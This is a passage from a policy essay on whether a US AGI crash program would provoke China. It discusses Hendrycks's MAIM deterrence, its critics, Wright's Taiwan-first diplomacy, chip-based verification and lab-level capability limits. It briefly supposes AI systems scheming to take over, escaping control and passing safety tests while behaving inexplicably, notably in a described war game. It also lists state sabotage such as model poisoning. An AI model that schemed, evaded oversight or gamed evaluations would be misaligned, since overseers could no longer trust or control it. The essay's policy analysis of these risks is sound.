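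Four months later, "Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicted that rivals would sabotage any country that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains the reasoning in more detail. The danger point is what it calls an intelligence recursion, fully automated AI research that could start an intelligence explosion. If one country got there first, its rivals could not rely on its promises to use its power peacefully. If it lost control of its AI, other countries would suffer too, so even its allies would have reason to be alarmed.

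Sabotage is also feasible. The largest data centers are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, security at most AI labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a series of escalating actions, from cyberattacks and poisoning a rival's models to destroying data centers or chip factories. States have sabotaged nuclear programs before, as when the United States and Israel used cyberattacks against Iran's and the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's.

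A rough inequality, which is not from any of these works, shows what the prediction depends on. Suppose Chinese leaders think an American project has a probability *q* of leaving China at America's mercy, and that sabotage has a probability *s* of preventing this. Let *D* be the harm of being dominated, *e* the probability that sabotage starts a war, and *W* the harm of that war. Sabotage then looks worthwhile if

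*q* × *s* × *D* > *e* × *W*

If Beijing saw domination and war as equally bad, and put *q* at 50 percent and *s* at 40 percent, it would take the risk as long as it thought the chance of war was below 20 percent. A public crash program would raise *q*, because the American government would have announced what it was trying to do. The Americans could lower *s* by hardening their data centers, but that takes time, and a rival who expects *s* to fall has a reason to strike early.

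Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, give reasons to think China would not attack an American AGI project. AI might improve gradually, without one country suddenly pulling ahead, and China might steal the American model instead of attacking. The Americans could rebuild a damaged data center or move the training elsewhere. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If so, a crash program would be less likely to start a war than Wright fears, though it could still make China race harder.

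### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks and his co-authors want to use this danger as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If each country knows that a bid for dominance would bring sabotage, neither should make one. They want governments to discuss which kinds of AI development they would not tolerate, agree on steps of escalation, and give each other ways to check what is happening in data centers. They also advise against hardening data centers in ways that would look like preparation for a breakout.

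Wildeford and Delaney object that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI progress comes in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. The work might also be hard to see from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a usable red line, and that under most projections, rivals would have months or years to react to it. They also say that a threat can work without a precise trigger. For instance, nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly how much damage would bring a nuclear response.

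Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation raised a harder problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its program whether it gives the program up or has it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push a determined racer toward less dangerous methods and make it spend money on defenses. That would help, but much less than preventing the race.

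The deterrent also depends on both governments understanding it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if the main parties already believe in it, and predicts that better hardware and algorithms will make any such arrangement temporary. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that MAIM also assumes there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before anyone builds AI smarter than people.

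Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably reply that many of these criticisms apply to any race for superintelligence. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack whether or not anyone called the situation MAIM. This reply defends their proposal, but it also supports Wright's case against racing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise think an all-out race would seriously endanger American security. They would make the AI industry more resilient, whereas Hendrycks would deliberately leave it vulnerable.

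### Where Wright and Hendrycks part

Wright and Hendrycks agree that a country nearing AGI could frighten its rival into extreme measures. They disagree about whether fear of those measures would keep the peace. In his introduction to their podcast, Wright says he realized only afterward that he had never stated his main objection outright. He thinks the rules of MAIM are fuzzier than those of nuclear deterrence, and that each side's actions are easier to misread.

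Wright's example is the chip controls, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang all support. He suspects that China finds them much more threatening than American officials realize. MAIM would require those officials to know reliably when a rival feels threatened. This takes what he calls cognitive empathy, which means understanding how another party sees a situation without necessarily sharing its feelings or approving of it. He thinks the United States has historically been very bad at this.

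Hendrycks and Khoja accept that talks may fail to make the limits clear. In that case, they write, early sabotage would signal that a country had crossed a line. Wright's objection seems strongest here. A cyberattack that Beijing meant as a warning might look to Washington like the start of a war, and the Americans would have to decide which it was while their data centers were failing.

### Tegmark's objection

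The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, opposed the commission's program because he expects AGI to set off an intelligence explosion that nobody knows how to control. This objection has little to do with China's reaction. *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark 2024), published the day after the commission's report, called an AGI race "a suicide race". Tegmark had already argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei's strategy was contrary to American security interests. He wants the United States to build "Tool AI" instead, for uses such as science, medicine and defense.

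If Tegmark is right, the program would be a disaster even if China did nothing, because whoever built AGI first would lose control of it. A reliable method of controlling AGI would address Tegmark's objection but not Wright's, since a controllable American AGI might frighten China even more.

Tegmark claims more than his evidence supports. He calls an uncontrollable superintelligence the "almost inevitable result" of a race, but cites a 2023 warning from AI company leaders and researchers that AI could cause human extinction. Nobody has a reliable method of control, which is a good reason not to hurry but does not show that researchers would fail to find one.

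### The war game

Labenz had also taken part in a four-hour war game at the Berkeley conference. In its scenario, set in 2027, AI could do the work of an ordinary office employee at the start of the year and was more powerful than people by the end. OpenAI was ahead, with China slightly behind. The players took roles such as the president, Congress and OpenAI, and the player who represented the AI systems secretly rolled dice to decide whether the systems were benevolent or scheming to take over.

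Labenz played the safety teams, the press and the public. The AI passed his tests but sometimes behaved in ways he couldn't explain, and he decided that no test he could run in the time available would justify going faster. He demanded speed limits. The player running OpenAI refused on the grounds that China would win, so Labenz blew the whistle to Congress, which formed a committee that did little.

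War over Taiwan broke out when the Chinese government saw that it was about to run out of options. Labenz compared its position to Japan's after the United States cut off its oil in 1941. Before rolling dice for the result, the players put the odds of an American win between one third and two thirds, even though the United States had the better AI. The fighting sank ships and shut down chip factories. Then the president gave the AI control of the armed forces, and it won decisively enough that China, which still had its nuclear weapons, accepted a face-saving peace. The players learned only afterward that the AI was benevolent.

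This was one game, and dice decided some of its main events. The organizers had built in fast progress and a narrow American lead, the conditions most likely to make China desperate. The players gave odds on who would win a war over Taiwan, not on whether one would happen. Another group might have negotiated in the first hour. The exercise can't show how Chinese leaders would behave, but it does show that war doesn't require a hostile AI, since the two countries fought even though the AI in the game was benevolent throughout.

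## What does Wright want instead, and could it work?

Wright wants the United States to repair its relationship with China first and negotiate over AI afterward. He told The Cognitive Revolution in November 2024 that his alternative to the race was "vague, unfortunately". When Labenz asked what a deal might look like, Wright said he would start by improving the relationship and didn't have many specific ideas.

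### The plan of November 2024

This order fits his 2023 view that two countries in a cold war would not accept the monitoring that AI rules need. He told Labenz that AI is much harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, but that the United States could reach a deal with Britain because neither country finds the other deeply threatening. Relations with China would have to move some way in that direction.

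First, Wright wants Americans to stop making good relations with China depend on how it treats its own people. He called what was happening to the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, horrible. But he thought the United States had no leverage over it, and said that even targeted sanctions had put innocent Uighurs out of work. He also said that if China complained about how many Americans sleep on the street, Americans would tell it to mind its own business.

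Next, the two leaders would exchange assurances over Taiwan. China would promise not to invade Taiwan or stage confrontational military displays for the rest of the American president's term. The president would promise to send Taiwan no more weapons and to do everything in his power to stop visits like Nancy Pelosi's in 2022 as speaker of the House. The leaders would also work out rules for the disputed islands near the Philippines.

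They would negotiate over AI only after that. Each side would have to reassure the other that it was not secretly building something that would give it global dominance. Wright suggested that they regularly exchange credible data and open their data centers to inspectors. He did not say what the data would cover or what would happen if the inspectors found a violation. He doubted China would reject this approach, but if it did, the United States would at least have tried.

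### What *The God Test* adds

In *The God Test*, Wright (2026) describes how communications technology has long been linking human minds into what the French priest and paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin saw as a planetary brain, which AI systems are now joining. Wright thinks AI makes a global brain "necessary because there are no realistic alternatives to it", which in practice means more international governance. He also warns that a badly built one could be a catastrophe, and writes that building a good one will take "a big reorientation of human thought".

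Much of that reorientation is cognitive empathy, a skill he thinks American officials lack. He blames its absence partly on attribution error, the tendency to blame a friend's bad behavior on circumstances but an enemy's on his character. We also dismiss an enemy's good deeds as a pose. If Wright is right, American officials would tend to read a sincere Chinese offer to slow down as a trick, and Chinese officials would do the same with an American one.

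Wright gave an example on Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026). Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, had criticized Trump for not objecting at a Beijing summit to China's rough treatment of its neighbors. Wright replied, "Once you have invaded Venezuela, you just can't say, 'Don't bump Philippines boats.'" He agreed that China had been heavy-handed, but argued that the Chinese would have laughed at the complaint and that an American diplomat should have known it.

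The book's other main idea for foreign policy is what Wright calls organic transparency. Countries that trade, travel and do research together learn about each other without formal inspections. "The scientists have drinks after the conference," he told the law professor Jack Goldsmith in *The God Test*, an interview named after the book. Business people hear what is going on in corporate labs. During the Cold War, he said, Americans felt sure that France and Britain were not plotting against them, partly because the countries had so many dealings with each other.

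Goldsmith answered that the Western allies cooperated because the United States subsidized the alliance and protected its members, which it will not do for China. Labenz had pointed out in 2024 that European scientists exchanged letters and spoke one another's languages before the First World War, and their countries fought anyway. Organic transparency would also reveal least about secret government work, because people with security clearances can't discuss it informally. This gives Wright another reason to oppose the commission's program, which could have moved work from corporate labs into classified ones.

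### "But China!"

Wright wants AI development to slow down so that societies have time to adapt. When a company objects that a rule would slow it down, he would answer, "I think that's a feature, not a bug." The company's next argument is usually "But China!", meaning that American restraint would let China win.

Wright's main answer is that national policy can't protect a nation from this technology. An AI-designed virus, or a hacking program that copies itself between data centers, will cross borders whoever is ahead. Americans therefore need some assurance about what is happening in China even if they win the race. He also thinks the disruption from a headlong race would make an authoritarian takeover from within more likely, so the race could bring about what its supporters say they want to prevent.

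Rozenshtein, who interviewed Wright for Lawfare, was not satisfied and pointed out that even extreme China hawks would like to cooperate with China if they could, just as American strategists in the early Cold War would have liked a friendly Soviet Union. He asked what institutions would make cooperation last. Wright said he preferred "global governance" to "world government", because a world government that turned totalitarian would have no rivals. He wants power to stay as decentralized as possible, and thinks the United States and China could do a lot by themselves. In this answer, Wright describes the kind of institution he wants but does not explain what would make the two countries keep a bargain.

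In The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, recorded for the book's release, Labenz made the best case he could to Wright for Anthropic's position. It resembles Aschenbrenner's argument for a long lead, with the added claim that making AI safe may need help from powerful AI. Labenz thought people at Anthropic expected their lead to give them perhaps three to six months for this work at the most dangerous point, in 2028 or 2029. Wright admitted that his own plan also left little room for error. But he thought the difficulty was a reason to slow down and use the extra time to build international cooperation.

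That works if both countries slow down. If the United States slowed down alone, it would use up its lead early and might have none left for the dangerous period. Wright wants the slowdown to be coordinated, so his proposal depends largely on whether China would agree to one and keep to it.

### Is it too much to ask?

Goldsmith raised the most detailed objections to global governance. He said the treaty against biological weapons has failed, partly because research that could produce them also has peaceful uses and verification is difficult. He thought biological weapons were among the easiest to govern of the risks Wright describes. Agreements of this kind take decades, and a global one would eventually involve about 190 countries. Goldsmith said the book had left him "much more pessimistic".

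Wright replied that the biological weapons treaty has no enforcement mechanism even on paper, whereas the chemical weapons treaty at least has penalties. He hopes fear will speed things up. He said people respond more strongly to threats that seem alive, and AI seems more alive than climate change. He thinks it may take a near miss or a modest catastrophe. He had no real answer on the shortage of time and did not claim to be optimistic. "I'm just saying this is what I think needs to happen," he said.

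In *The US-China AI Race*, Wright (2026) also talked with Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, about whether a global pause was possible. One part of their conversation, recorded on June 8, is titled "The case against global AI governance".

Reviewers were divided about the book. Kuo, in *But China!*, called it one of the best he had read on AI, though he is an old ally of Wright's who used to promote cognitive empathy under the name "informed empathy". Publishers Weekly's *The God Test* found it "intriguing but unconvincing". In The New Republic's *Adopt AI or Die?*, Jacob Bacharach compared its reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God in case he exists. The comparison fits Wright's worries about superintelligence better than his worries about jobs and bioweapons, which don't depend on anyone building superintelligence.

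In a friendly review for UnHerd, Scialabba (2026) accepted that the case for international governance was a "no-brainer", but added that the same was true of nuclear disarmament 60 years earlier and of controlling greenhouse gases 30 years earlier.

### Could anyone check an agreement?

Wright told Goldsmith that a pause in training major new models is "probably the easiest verification case you can imagine", because a huge training cluster is not hard to spot. More detailed rules would be harder to check. Scialabba thinks a catastrophic AI would be harder to detect than a bomb program because it would not need a large industrial complex. That is true of misusing an existing model, but training the most advanced models still takes enormous data centers.

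But seeing a data center is not enough, because, as Labenz pointed out in 2024, nobody can tell from outside what the computers are doing. He imagined a joint laboratory on a Pacific island, with its own nuclear reactor and no internet connection, but recognized that each country would suspect the other of continuing to work in secret at home.

Engineers have proposed ways to look inside. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer keeps records of each training run, and inspectors take a sample of chips and check that the snapshots match the records. If a forbidden project uses a fraction *f* of a country's chips, and inspectors check *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of the project's chips is

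1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the project uses 1 percent of the chips, a random sample of 300 gives inspectors about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that it uses. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so Shavit's scheme also requires governments to track chips from the factory onward. American chip controls make tracking harder, since they have created a black market and given China a reason to make its own chips.

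*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, and protection for whistleblowers. It concludes that governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on large AI projects, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools. Labenz said in 2026 that hopes for a government push on this kind of work had faded after Trump won the 2024 election.

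Better tools would also weaken the case for Wright's order of events, since inspections matter most between countries that don't trust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit nuclear arms in 1972, while they were still enemies. They could do so partly because satellites let each side count the other's missiles without permission. But satellites can't show what a chip is computing. The superpowers accepted regular inspections of each other's missile sites only in 1987, when relations were improving, which gives Wright's order some support.

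### Why a country might cheat

*The God Test*, Wright's book, describes how Kennedy and Khrushchev used cognitive empathy to settle the Cuban Missile Crisis. In a review with the same title, a blogger who has followed Wright for about 15 years argues that nuclear weapons are a poor model for AI. Two countries that both give up nuclear weapons may be no worse off, he says, whereas companies and governments that stopped work on AI would lose the immediate profits it brings. He also complains that Wright hardly considers in the book whether his policy is feasible.

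The racing game from earlier shows how much this matters. In the version where a lone racer might lose control of its AGI, each country got 3 if both held back, and a country racing alone got 2. Suppose racing also brings a private gain of *b*. Breaking the agreement is then worth 2 + *b*, so restraint is stable only if *b* is less than 1. Now suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, and that a cheat who is caught loses *F*, perhaps through trade sanctions. Restraint is then stable if

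*d* × *F* > *b* − 1

If cheating brings a private gain of 2 and the penalty for being caught is 4, inspectors would have to catch only a little more than one cheat in four to deter it. So verification doesn't have to be perfect, provided the penalty comes before cheating brings a decisive strategic advantage. After that, the cheat might never face the penalty.

### American politics and Taiwan

One of the best objections to Wright's plan is one he raised against Aschenbrenner's. He doubted that the United States could carry out Aschenbrenner's strategy because American foreign policy is so inconsistent: "We have a new president every 4 years." Wright's plan would also take years, and a Chinese leader might reasonably wonder whether the next president would keep to it. Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, three years after Obama made it.

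Wright's Taiwan bargain partly allows for this, since it asks each leader for promises that last only one presidential term. He also admitted that domestic politics can make the United States the unreliable partner. He told Goldsmith that the remedy would be something like a grassroots movement that resists politicians who benefit from fear.

The Taiwan bargain also has problems. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to making defensive weapons available to the island, so a president who promised to stop would face a fight in Congress. The two promises are also unequal, because China could break its promise in a day and Taiwan could not quickly make up for several years of missed deliveries. An invasion might be easier by the end of the term, in which case the concession would have encouraged the war Wright wants to prevent.

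He did not address this danger when he proposed the bargain. His earlier argument suggests part of an answer, that a steady flow of American weapons gives China a reason to attack before Taiwan gets stronger. Stopping the flow would remove that reason, but also some of what deters an attack. A safer version of the bargain might suspend deliveries for a few months at a time and resume them if Chinese warships came back.

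### Steps so far

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Labenz called this the absolute minimum one could hope for. The agreement does not provide for inspections or limit how capable AI may become.

Official talks went further in 2026. Wright told Goldsmith in June that the United States and China had no systematic dialogue on AI a few months earlier, but were now discussing how to keep terrorists and other non-state actors from misusing it. Neither government has to slow down its own AI to cooperate on that. The talks also started without the reconciliation that Wright thinks should come first. He accepts that tense rivals can make some deals, but expects that a few separate agreements will not be enough.

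Some AI companies have also begun to discuss limits. In a 2026 paper on AI that improves itself, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown or pause and proposed studying what that would require. Wright gave the company credit but wondered why it was only starting now. "Surely this isn't the first time it's occurred to you," he said.

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Because the agreement would be among labs rather than governments, it would cover China only if Chinese labs joined.

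OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower scores are better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Even a perfect measure would work only on models that labs let others test, so a limit that included China would still need a way to find secret models.
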